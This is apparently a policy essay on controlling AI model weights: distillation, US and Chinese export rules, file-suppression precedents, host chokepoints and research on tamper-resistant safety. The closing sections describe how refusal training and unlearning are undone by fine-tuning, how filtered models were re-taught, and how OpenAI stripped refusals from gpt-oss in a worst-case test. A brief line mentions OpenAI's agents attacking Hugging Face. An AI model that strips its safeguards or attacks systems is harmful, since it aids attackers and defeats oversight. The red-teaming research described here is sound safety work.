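Lambert doubts, however, that distillation was crucial for these companies. It helps most when a developer lacks its own way of teaching a skill, and a model sometimes gets worse after training on a stronger model's answers. Distillation also cannot replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training software rewards the attempts that succeed. The model being trained has to make those attempts itself, and generating them takes most of the computing power. Lambert and Anthropic agree that a company using distillation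 therefore still needs plenty of chips.

Just Security gives the extraction campaigns more weight, arguing that engineering alone does not explain how Chinese developers achieved so much with so few chips. Anthropic also says that these developers' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. But measuring the effect would require comparing two similar models, one trained with the extracted data and one without it, which only the accused companies could do. If open models fell further behind after October 2026, that would be some evidence for Anthropic's view, though the effect might be hidden if distillers had switched to another provider.

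US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has claimed that distillers "can never get ahead" of the developers they copy. Lambert disagrees because a distilled model can also learn from other sources, and he recalls that Anthropic's medium-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of its larger Opus model. For misuse, it matters more that distillation can copy a model's skills without copying its refusals. Anthropic says that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, distilled cyber skills from American models for GLM-5.3, and that users can easily get around GLM-5.3's safeguards. Z.AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the accusation.

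### A licence for closed weights

The first attempt to control weights by law was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule was mostly about chips, but BIS also used it to add entry 4E091 to the US control list, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and some allied countries. The entry dealt only with the weight files, not with the question-answering services that distillation needs.

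BIS exempted all published weights from the licence requirement, in line with US export law's exclusion for published material. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that nobody could have contained them anyway. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in India, but not to publish them worldwide. Few developers of the most expensive closed models would want to publish their weights, so this gap mattered less in practice.

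The Trump administration dropped the rule before most of its requirements were due to begin, so its weight control provides no evidence about whether such licences work. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, expected many controls on AI software to be ineffective and noted that existing ones covered only a narrow set of closed models. Even a fully enforced rule would not have affected Chinese models trained below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and according to ChinaTalk (2026), no released Chinese model had crossed it by late October 2026.

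### The June 2026 letter

The next American attempt was much faster. A Commerce Department letter of 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order took both models offline. Officials had learned that a researcher at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the same weakness affected models that had been on the market for months.

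Americans lost access too because Anthropic, by its own account, could not separate them from foreign users at such short notice. On 26 June the department allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, though Mythos 5 stayed restricted.

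This is the clearest case of a government stopping the use of an AI model that was already on sale. The government needed no customs searches because one company controlled every server that ran the models. But the letter blocked the American hospital as well as the foreign hacker. Uren thinks it would probably have stopped Chinese distillation too, for the same reason.

### Is access an export?

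The letter's legal basis is doubtful for much the same reason as BIS's power over rented chips. Claude's weights did not move, and a user abroad only sent questions and received answers. An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown (Mondaq, 2026) cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code.

The government's best argument is that giving controlled information to a foreigner inside the United States already counts as exporting it, and that a model that explains how to exploit a software flaw has the same effect. The analogy works fairly well for answers that contain controlled information, but the letter covered every use of the two models, including requests such as shortening an email, for which the analogy works badly.

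Mayer Brown raises two narrower objections. The law defines controlled "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter did not name one. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but it required a licence for foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. The government had lifted the controls by July, so the court may never have to decide whether they were lawful.

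Governments can also get access limited without a formal order. On 26 June another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of trusted partners. It called this a short-term step. As long as the developer agrees, the question of legal authority does not arise.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed their own controls, in Announcement 48. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. A developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

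| Test | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ training operations | No released Chinese model by 20 October 2026; the largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four models since mid-2024, including Kimi K3 |
| A place in the global top ten | Unclear, since the ranking can be for performance, usage, safety or training efficiency |

The largest training run by China's developers would have to grow fivefold to reach the first test, which leaves them considerable room. The second test covers the largest models, but developers could easily avoid it by building one with 1.9 trillion parameters. Parameter count is also a poor measure of danger. American government testers judged Z.AI's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, yet ChinaTalk reports that none of Z.AI's models has as many as 2 trillion parameters. Only the ranking test could cover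 GLM-5.3, and the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

The ministries took the opposite approach to access from the American letter. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that foreign customers could still use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API. Putting the same model on servers abroad would count as an export. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to keep the weights in the country, since a remote user never receives them. It does not address misuse through the service, which the provider still has to prevent.

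The draft excludes technology that is already public, so it would not cover Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July, despite the model's size. ChinaTalk notes that this gives other developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. A new model would apparently need a licence for its first publication, because it is not public until then. But according to Global Times, the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source work, under which exports could proceed as soon as the developer registers them. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites an analyst who says it is unclear what this would mean in practice.

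The ministry says it wants to keep dangerous technology away from criminals and other non-state actors. This is plausible for some entries, such as the proposed ban on exporting certain AI tools that write malicious code to attack critical systems. It is much less plausible for the weights, because the draft would automatically approve their publication, which would make them available to any criminal with an internet connection. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models as mainly protection for Chinese intellectual property. The controls would also give Beijing a record of what developers plan to release and a procedure it could later make stricter.

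One part has been in force since 16 October. Exporters must register sales and foreign licences of the listed technologies, including deals they had started but not finished by that date. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the requirement also covers changes that put Chinese technology owners under foreign control. The registration form has a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases, but the announcement does not clearly require developers to register before publishing weights.

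The consultation ended on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), dated 17 November, still treats the licences and bans as a draft and warns companies not to rely on the promised exemptions yet. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also describes the changes as a proposal, although the firm's lawyers may have written it before the consultation closed. The registration duty lasts until the final list takes effect.

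### What each control could reach

| Control | What it could stop | When it applied | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security at the developer | Theft of the file | Until publication | Distillation through the service |
| Anthropic's distillation defences | Large-scale copying of Claude's reasoning | While distillers use Claude | Other providers and data already collected |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Unlicensed exports of closed weights above 10²⁶ operations | Never enforced | All published weights |
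| Commerce letter | All public use of two hosted models | From 12 June 2026, until 1 July for Fable 5 | Every other model |
| Announcement 48 | Unlicensed exports of new Chinese weights above a threshold | Registration since 16 October 2026, licences still a draft | Public weights and hosted access |

The American measures targeted companies that had no plans to publish their best weights. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where Washington cannot require a developer to get a licence before publishing weights. Beijing can, but it may have little time to act. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 15 July 2026 and published the weights before the end of the month, so a government that first learned of the model at launch would have had about two weeks to test it and decide whether to stop the release.

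## Attempts to suppress files after publication

Governments and companies tried to suppress digital files long before anyone published a large AI model. American officials fought the spread of encryption software in the 1990s and of 3D-printable gun designs from 2013, and film studios have persuaded courts to block hundreds of piracy sites. None of these campaigns eliminated the files, but several changed how ordinary people and companies behaved, which is sometimes a worthwhile aim.

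### Encryption code and gun files

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s US law treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. The programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away his encryption program PGP in 1991, other people put it on the internet, and it soon had users abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. By then his supporters had printed the program's source code as a book, because the government did not restrict the export of books, and volunteers in Europe later scanned the pages back into a computer.

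Two academics challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995. In 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case with more judges, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing took place. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. An appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, then sent his case back to the lower court because the rules had changed.

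Under the rules of January 2000, someone who published encryption source code mostly had to tell the government where to find it. The lawsuits were one reason for the change. American software companies had also complained for years that they were losing foreign customers, and strong encryption was already available from other countries.

The old controls did affect what companies sold. Netscape's browser came in a strong version for Americans with 128-bit keys and a weak one for export with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try:

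**2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶**

In 1995 a French student decrypted a message from the export version in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations. Foreign bank customers who used the standard browser therefore had poor protection, while criminals who cared about secrecy could download PGP. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys, because nobody had removed the code.

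Gun design files are a closer match for model weights, because a machine can turn them directly into something dangerous. In May 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed published the design of the Liberator, a mostly plastic, 3D-printable pistol. Within days the State Department told the company to take the files down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies were on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. Defense Distributed sued in 2015. An appeals court refused to suspend the export rules during the case, without deciding the free-speech question, and in 2018 the government settled and agreed to let the company publish. Several states then sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked publication again.

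The Commerce Department took over control of most of these files, and under a rule that survived this litigation, a gun file that is ready to go into a 3D printer stays controlled even after someone has posted it online. This exception matters for AI because it shows that regulators can revise the published exclusion. BIS left published weights out of the AI Diffusion Rule because it judged that their economic and social benefits "currently outweigh the risks", according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum essay that quotes the rule.

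The exception has not kept gun designs from people who badly want them. In 2020 a designer in Europe released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that people can build without regulated gun parts. Rebels in Myanmar have since made it and used it in combat. They still needed printers, metal and some skill, and those requirements have probably limited home-made guns more than the law on files has.

### What blocking did to film piracy

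The best measurements of suppression come from film piracy. British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in May 2012, another 19 sites in late 2013 and 53 more in November 2014. Brett Danaher and co-authors studied all three waves using the browsing records of a panel of British internet users. They compared heavy users of the blocked sites with people who had used them little or not at all, before and after each block. The comparison assumes that the two groups' habits would have changed in parallel without the block.

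| Wave | Sites blocked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2012 | 1 | No clear rise in legal viewing; users moved to other piracy sites, copies of the blocked site, or tools that hide a user's location |
| Late 2013 | 19 | Use of paid streaming sites rose about 12% among affected users |
| November 2014 | 53 | Visits to the blocked sites fell 90%, total piracy by affected users fell 22%, and visits to paid streaming sites rose 6% |

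In the 2013 wave, the lightest users of the blocked sites increased their paid streaming by 3.5% and the heaviest by 23.6%. The larger increase among the people most affected makes it more likely that the block caused the change. The film industry's trade association gave money to the research centre behind the study, but the study also found that the 2012 block failed, which was not the result the industry wanted. Researchers in the Netherlands also found no lasting effect from blocking The Pirate Bay alone.

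The figures for 2014 also reveal how much the block left untouched. If visits to the blocked sites fell by 90%, use of other piracy sites did not rise, and total piracy fell by 22%, the blocked sites must have accounted for about a quarter of affected users' piracy:

**0.22 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.24**

Even a list of 53 sites covered only about a quarter of the activity. Blocking many sites worked better than blocking one because finding a substitute became tedious, and many people gave up and watched Netflix instead.

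Shutting a site down completely can have a short-lived effect too. German police closed the streaming site kino.to in June 2011. Luis Aguiar and colleagues found that its users' piracy fell by about 30% over the next four weeks, but their use of licensed sites rose by only 2.5%. New piracy sites then split the audience, so the next shutdown would have had to target several sites.

Part of this evidence applies to AI. Most people who use open-weight models find them on a few large sites, and if several of those sites removed a model at once, many casual users would settle for a different one. But a block has many chances to stop film pirates, because they come back for every new film, while someone who wants a model's weights needs only one successful download. The evidence is therefore a better guide to how blocking would affect hosted models, which users have to reach every time they ask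 a question.

Danaher's team also measured the average user, whereas a government worried about biological weapons cares about a few exceptional ones. A 22% cut in piracy helps a studio because each person who stops pirating may become a customer, but the same cut in the number of people with access to a dangerous model may leave every serious attacker with a copy. Pirates also had a legal substitute that was nearly as good, while no legal service offers attackers a model that will help with an attack.

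### Who still handles a published model

Developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, but most users still depend on other companies to find, run or pay for the model. The ratings below are judgements about whether each control point could stop four kinds of user.

| Control point | Casual user | Ordinary firm | Determined group | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download platforms | Mostly | Mostly | Delay only | No |
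| Clouds and inference providers | Mostly, for large models | Mostly | Partly | No |
| App stores | Partly | Barely | No | No |
| Corporate and government buyers | No | Yes | No | No |
| Payment companies | Partly | Mostly | Partly | No |
| The developer's next release | Yes, for the new model | Yes, for the new model | Unless it steals a copy | Unless it steals a copy or builds its own |

The main download platforms, Hugging Face and GitHub in the United States and Alibaba's ModelScope in China, can remove a model in minutes. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because they had left out a required test for toxic output. Users had already copied the files and put them back on Hugging Face. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, published in Graham Webster's newsletter Transpacifica, concludes that if China ordered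 its developers to withdraw a model after release, the order would have no practical effect because there would be copies online. This is right about people who look for the file but slightly overstated for casual users, who often try whatever is on a platform's front page.

Cloud companies and inference providers have more control because they deal with their customers continuously. A company that hosts an open model can log requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does. A cloud company that rents out bare machines knows who is paying but usually not which model is running. Governments can require such companies to look more closely. BIS's November rule on remote access, for example, requires overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to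 block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). But the rule is aimed at large customers from particular countries, so it would not affect someone who rents sixteen chips in Germany to run Kimi K3. These companies also can't do much about a model small enough to run on a user's own machine.

Apple and Google control the main app stores. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of DeepSeek's app suspended from both stores in the country for about two months. People who already had the app could keep using it, the website stayed available, and the suspension did not affect the model's weights. App stores can keep a hosted chatbot from people who would not look for it elsewhere, but they can do very little to stop people from running a model on their own machines.

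Buyers can refuse to use a model. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, other states followed, and the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. Such bans can protect an agency from hidden flaws in a model or dependence on a foreign supplier, but they don't prevent misuse by outsiders. A ban on "Chinese AI" by brand name would also miss models that others have built on Chinese ones and renamed. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that people found from its configuration files that Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government helped to fund, was built on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen.

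Payment companies can pressure sites that depend on card payments. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models made to imitate real people after pressure from its payment processors. By July the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face, where users had organised to upload them. The result was the same as with films on the Pirate Bay in 2012. Card companies have more influence over chip rental than over free downloads, which involve no payment, but a determined group can still rent chips through a front company or with cryptocurrency.

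### The next release

The developer of a published model can still withhold its next one, or may be unable to finish it on time. This is the only control point in the table that would stop almost everyone, but it covers only unpublished models. Developers sometimes withhold models for commercial reasons. Alibaba kept its best model closed in the spring of 2026, while DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI kept publishing theirs.

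Beijing could also decide for Chinese developers whether to release their models. In July 2026 Reuters revealed that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including the option of barring public release (CNAS, 2026). Nine days after the report, President Xi urged the world to encourage open source. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a compromise in which developers freely release basic models, frontier models go through a security review, and the most sensitive ones stay in China. CNAS, introducing its October essay *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, describes the ministry's draft export controls as a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open weights. The promise of automatic licences for open-source work makes it hard to know how large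 the shift would be.

Washington can influence the next Chinese release only indirectly, through chip controls and American developers' defences against distillation. Early reports suggest that both are having some effect. Z.AI did not release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 as planned, partly because American models were getting harder to distil, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The source thought the new limits on overseas computing could delay the release until 2027. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the company's major releases could come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it lost all its overseas computing power, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027.

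A developer that releases a model every six months has a newest model that is, on average, three months old. If it releases one every twelve months, the average age is six months:

**Average age of the newest release = interval between releases ÷ 2**

So doubling Moonshot's release interval would make its newest model three months older on average, on top of how far behind it was at release. Competition would offset some of this delay. If two developers each released one model a year, six months apart, users would still get a new model every six months. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the week that Reuters reported the delay to GLM-5.5, and said GLM-5.4 performed as well as models three or four times its size.

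The claims about delay rest on a few anonymous sources, some of whom may want the curbs lifted, and AI developers miss deadlines for many reasons. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects defences against distillation to slow updates to existing models fairly soon, because distilled data is mainly useful late in training. He expects limits on computing power to have a major impact on the large pre-training runs behind new flagships. If he is right, the chip limits should have their main effect in 2027, so nobody can observe it yet.

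### The dispute after Kimi K3

In July 2026, what to do about models that were already public became an urgent question in Washington. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 displaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched front-end coding ranking within a day of its release, the first time a Chinese model had led it. Officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, making hosts liable for offering them, and adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which bars American companies from exporting to listed foreign organisations without a licence.

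An Entity List designation would have been a poor tool for this purpose, because it restricts what Americans send to a company and does not by itself stop them from downloading what the company gives away. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 despite having been on the list since January 2025. The Straits Times reported that by October 2026 it was offering its products through Amazon's cloud service. A listing can still create legal risks for a company that sends technical information back to the developer, which may discourage cautious firms.

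The industry responded with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft published on 24 July with about 270 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Hugging Face, GitHub and Together AI. Many of these companies sell the chips, hosting or cloud capacity on which open models run, so a rule that made hosts liable would have affected them. The letter concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues against prohibition because attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability, and because a few closed providers would be single points of failure. It also asks policymakers not to treat all distillation as theft.

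Anthropic had not signed, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. A few days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated one. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would not reduce the risk of cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He said it would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. His argument is more credible because Anthropic would have been one of the companies protected.

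Amodei wanted three other things: tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He accepted that the testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part. He also disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years.

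The government has mostly left published models alone since then. In mid-November 2026 the Treasury Department and the White House science office were discussing a milder measure, which would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that it was unclear whether the plan was gaining support, and that officials had so far not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies. Two House committees were investigating American companies that use Chinese AI, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor and built one of its models on a version of Kimi. Existing bans cover government devices and systems, and no general ban on private use had appeared by early December. The administration's main action that autumn was the rule on overseas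 computing.

### Whether the law can reach hosts

The R Street Institute, which opposed the June order against Anthropic, argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls can work only where physical chokepoints exist. Cheung and Wang write that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. Khawam (2026), however, thinks in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication if applied at the right chokepoints.

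The sceptics are mostly right about the law as it stands. Export law's exclusion for published material covers open weights, and according to Harvard Law Review, sanctions law has a similar exception for "informational materials", which limits what a president can do with emergency economic powers. Export law is also a poor fit because it can stop an American company from sending a model abroad, while the officials who worried about Kimi K3 wanted to stop Americans from using a foreign one.

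Congress could still pass a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. That law made app stores and hosting companies liable for up to $5,000 per American user if they kept distributing the app while a Chinese company controlled it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and Apple and Google removed TikTok the next day. They restored it about a month later, after the new administration assured them that it would not enforce the penalties. The two companies that mattered complied with the law, but only while the government was willing to enforce it.

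TikTok also had one owner, one app and one set of servers, whereas anyone can rename, compress or retrain a published model. A law against hosting "Kimi K3" would therefore need to define how much a model has to change before it is a different one. A host could automatically compare files to find exact copies, but a small change would defeat that check, and modified versions are much harder to recognise.

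### Whether weights are speech

Any American law against publishing or hosting weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts would first have to decide whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026) considers this unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. Bernstein and Junger won protection for source code because programmers write it and read it to exchange ideas. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand or can learn much from reading two trillion numbers directly. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a court might not want a scientific publication's protection to depend on whether people or software read it.

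If weights are speech, the government can still regulate them. In 2001 an appeals court considered DeCSS, a short program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. It agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it or knowingly linking to it, because the order was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it expressed. A government that wanted to restrict weights would rely on the same distinction. (The order did not make DeCSS disappear. Protesters had already printed the code on T-shirts.)

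Licensing before publication is harder to defend because American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints. The judges who ruled for Bernstein objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline, and no duty to justify a refusal promptly in court. Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. That seems prudent, since a system with clear criteria, short deadlines and quick court review would be more likely to survive a legal challenge and would annoy developers less.

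Chinese developers probably cannot claim First Amendment protection for what they publish abroad, but their American users may be able to. The Supreme Court held in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive foreign political publications by mail without having to request them. The TikTok ruling gives the government only limited help, because the court relied heavily on the danger that China would collect data about American users, and a downloaded model running on a company's own servers need not send any data to China.

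Of the control points, a rule against publication is the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge. A requirement that commercial hosts identify their customers should be easier to defend, because it regulates a business service more than a publication. A government agency's decision not to buy a model restricts nobody's speech.

### Displacement and defence

Opponents of bans argue on practical grounds that users will move to other suppliers and that those who stop using a model will mostly be defenders. Just Security predicts that controls on open models would be porous and ineffective, and favours basing each model's release method on its risks. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that penalising open models at home would cede leadership in them to other countries.

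There is good evidence that users switch suppliers when a restriction covers only one. Pirate Bay users went to other sites, and Civitai's users went to Hugging Face. Z.AI's release of GLM-5.2, a popular example from AI, is much weaker evidence. Lawfare presents it as the market's response to the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic the day before. No developer can train and prepare a model overnight, so the order did not cause the release, though it may well have helped Z.AI find customers.

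When a restriction covers most of the market at once, less of the activity moves elsewhere, as the British blocks of 2013 and 2014 showed. A rule that applied to every large American host could therefore reduce use considerably, but it would also affect a lot of legitimate business. Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, an American marketplace for AI models, in mid-2026, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around for low prices, so its figures overstate the share across the whole economy, but the use is clearly not marginal.

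A made-up example shows why a ban and a screening duty have such different costs. Suppose that a million people use a model through hosts and 100 of them intend serious harm. A ban might stop 90% of the ordinary users but only 20% of the attackers, because attackers try harder:

**900,000 ordinary users ÷ 20 attackers = 45,000 ordinary users lost for each attacker stopped**

If the hosts instead kept offering the model and closed the accounts of users who asked for help with attacks, they might stop as many attackers and turn away far fewer customers. They could also report what they saw. A ban would push the remaining 80 attackers onto private machines or foreign services, where American hosts could no longer observe them. Hosts are therefore probably more useful for detecting misuse than for banning models, except when a model is so dangerous that even its ordinary use is not worth the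 risk.

The claim about defenders is strongest for computer security. Weak export-grade encryption left ordinary users exposed for years, and Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's agents attacked it. One incident does not show that defenders gain more than attackers overall, and Hugging Face might have managed with a closed model. But a security team that finds a flaw can often fix it for everyone, and it may need to handle attack code that a closed model refuses to process.

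Amodei argued that biology is different. A laboratory that uses an open model to design a vaccine still has to test it, manufacture it and get it to people, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. The July letter used examples from software, where its argument is strongest. A policy that treats all open models alike will probably be wrong for one of the two fields. Removing biological knowledge from a model before release, while leaving its security skills intact, would avoid this problem if developers could make the removal last.

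## Experiments on making released weights less usable for harm

Nobody can recall a published model, so some developers try to keep dangerous abilities out of it before release. For this to work, those abilities must stay absent even after users train the model further, and the model must still be good enough at everything else for people to want it.

### Refusing and never learning

Most safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests by showing it examples of refusals. The dangerous knowledge it has already picked up from its training text stays in the weights, and anyone who has downloaded them can undo the refusals with a little further training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for ordinary purposes.

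Other methods try to disrupt a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic after training, but these have not lasted well either. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that attackers could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred training steps or fewer, where a step is one adjustment of the weights.

With data filtering, the developer removes text on the dangerous subject before pre-training, so the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which should take much more work than uncovering knowledge that is already there.

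### What filtering achieved

O'Brien's team tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers first searched the text for words associated with biological threats. Their strictest filter dropped every document with at least two such words, which removed 8.4% of the main training documents. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

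The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. They did not test whether the models could help anyone make a weapon. WMDP-Bio is easy to game because always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question, and ran a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

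O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens of papers about the missing subject, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. They were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best earlier methods. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the filter removed many harmless documents, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that this could have effects that standard tests miss.

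The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. At the $4 an hour that a cloud company might charge:

**17 hours × 2 chips × $4 per hour = $136**

So computing power is no obstacle, since anyone who can run a few hundred training steps can run ten thousand. Good training text is harder to get. The attack used 24,453 documents from the WMDP project, whose creators said their datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Compiling truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. The protection filtering gives therefore depends on how hard that text is to find, which the experiment did not measure because the researchers already had the text.

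### When the information comes from outside

A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal response to a topic, stopped them from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and put relevant text in the prompt.

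In 2025 the researchers thought this weakness mattered little, since a person who can search for the information can read it without a model's help. O'Brien (2026) changed his mind by that autumn, when he wrote in a forum post that filtering alone was insufficient and worried that his earlier work had painted "a too rosy picture". He explained that he had been thinking of chatbots, but by 2026 AI agents were greatly speeding up his own experiments, even though he already knew how to code. An agent could similarly help an attacker by reading a stack of papers and planning the next step.

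A capable enough model might also work out the missing knowledge from ordinary chemistry and biology, as a reader objected when O'Brien first announced the results. A model with 6.9 billion parameters and no training as an assistant is a poor test of that, since leading open models are hundreds of times larger.

### What OpenAI's attack on its own model found

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the larger of its two models, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work, which assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Testing only the released version would reveal little about what such an attacker could do with the model.

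The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and its scores on general tests did not drop. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its performance on biology tasks while it used a web browser.

The altered model scored substantially higher than the released one on many biology tests. On long questions about making biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the rough expert baseline of 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's closed model, on a test of tacit knowledge, but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. In tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

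Most of the improvement came from ending the refusals and adding the browser. This fits O'Brien's later worry, since both changes help an attacker use information without first putting it into the weights.

The cyber training achieved much less. Wallace's team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, neither version completed an attack without hints. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on promising approaches.

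OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities already available in open models but did not significantly advance the frontier. Outside review matters because OpenAI wanted to release the model. METR reviewed the method but did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. Performing below o3 is also less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 had already outscored most expert virologists on troubleshooting questions. However, the trial with novices suggests that such scores may not translate into practical help.

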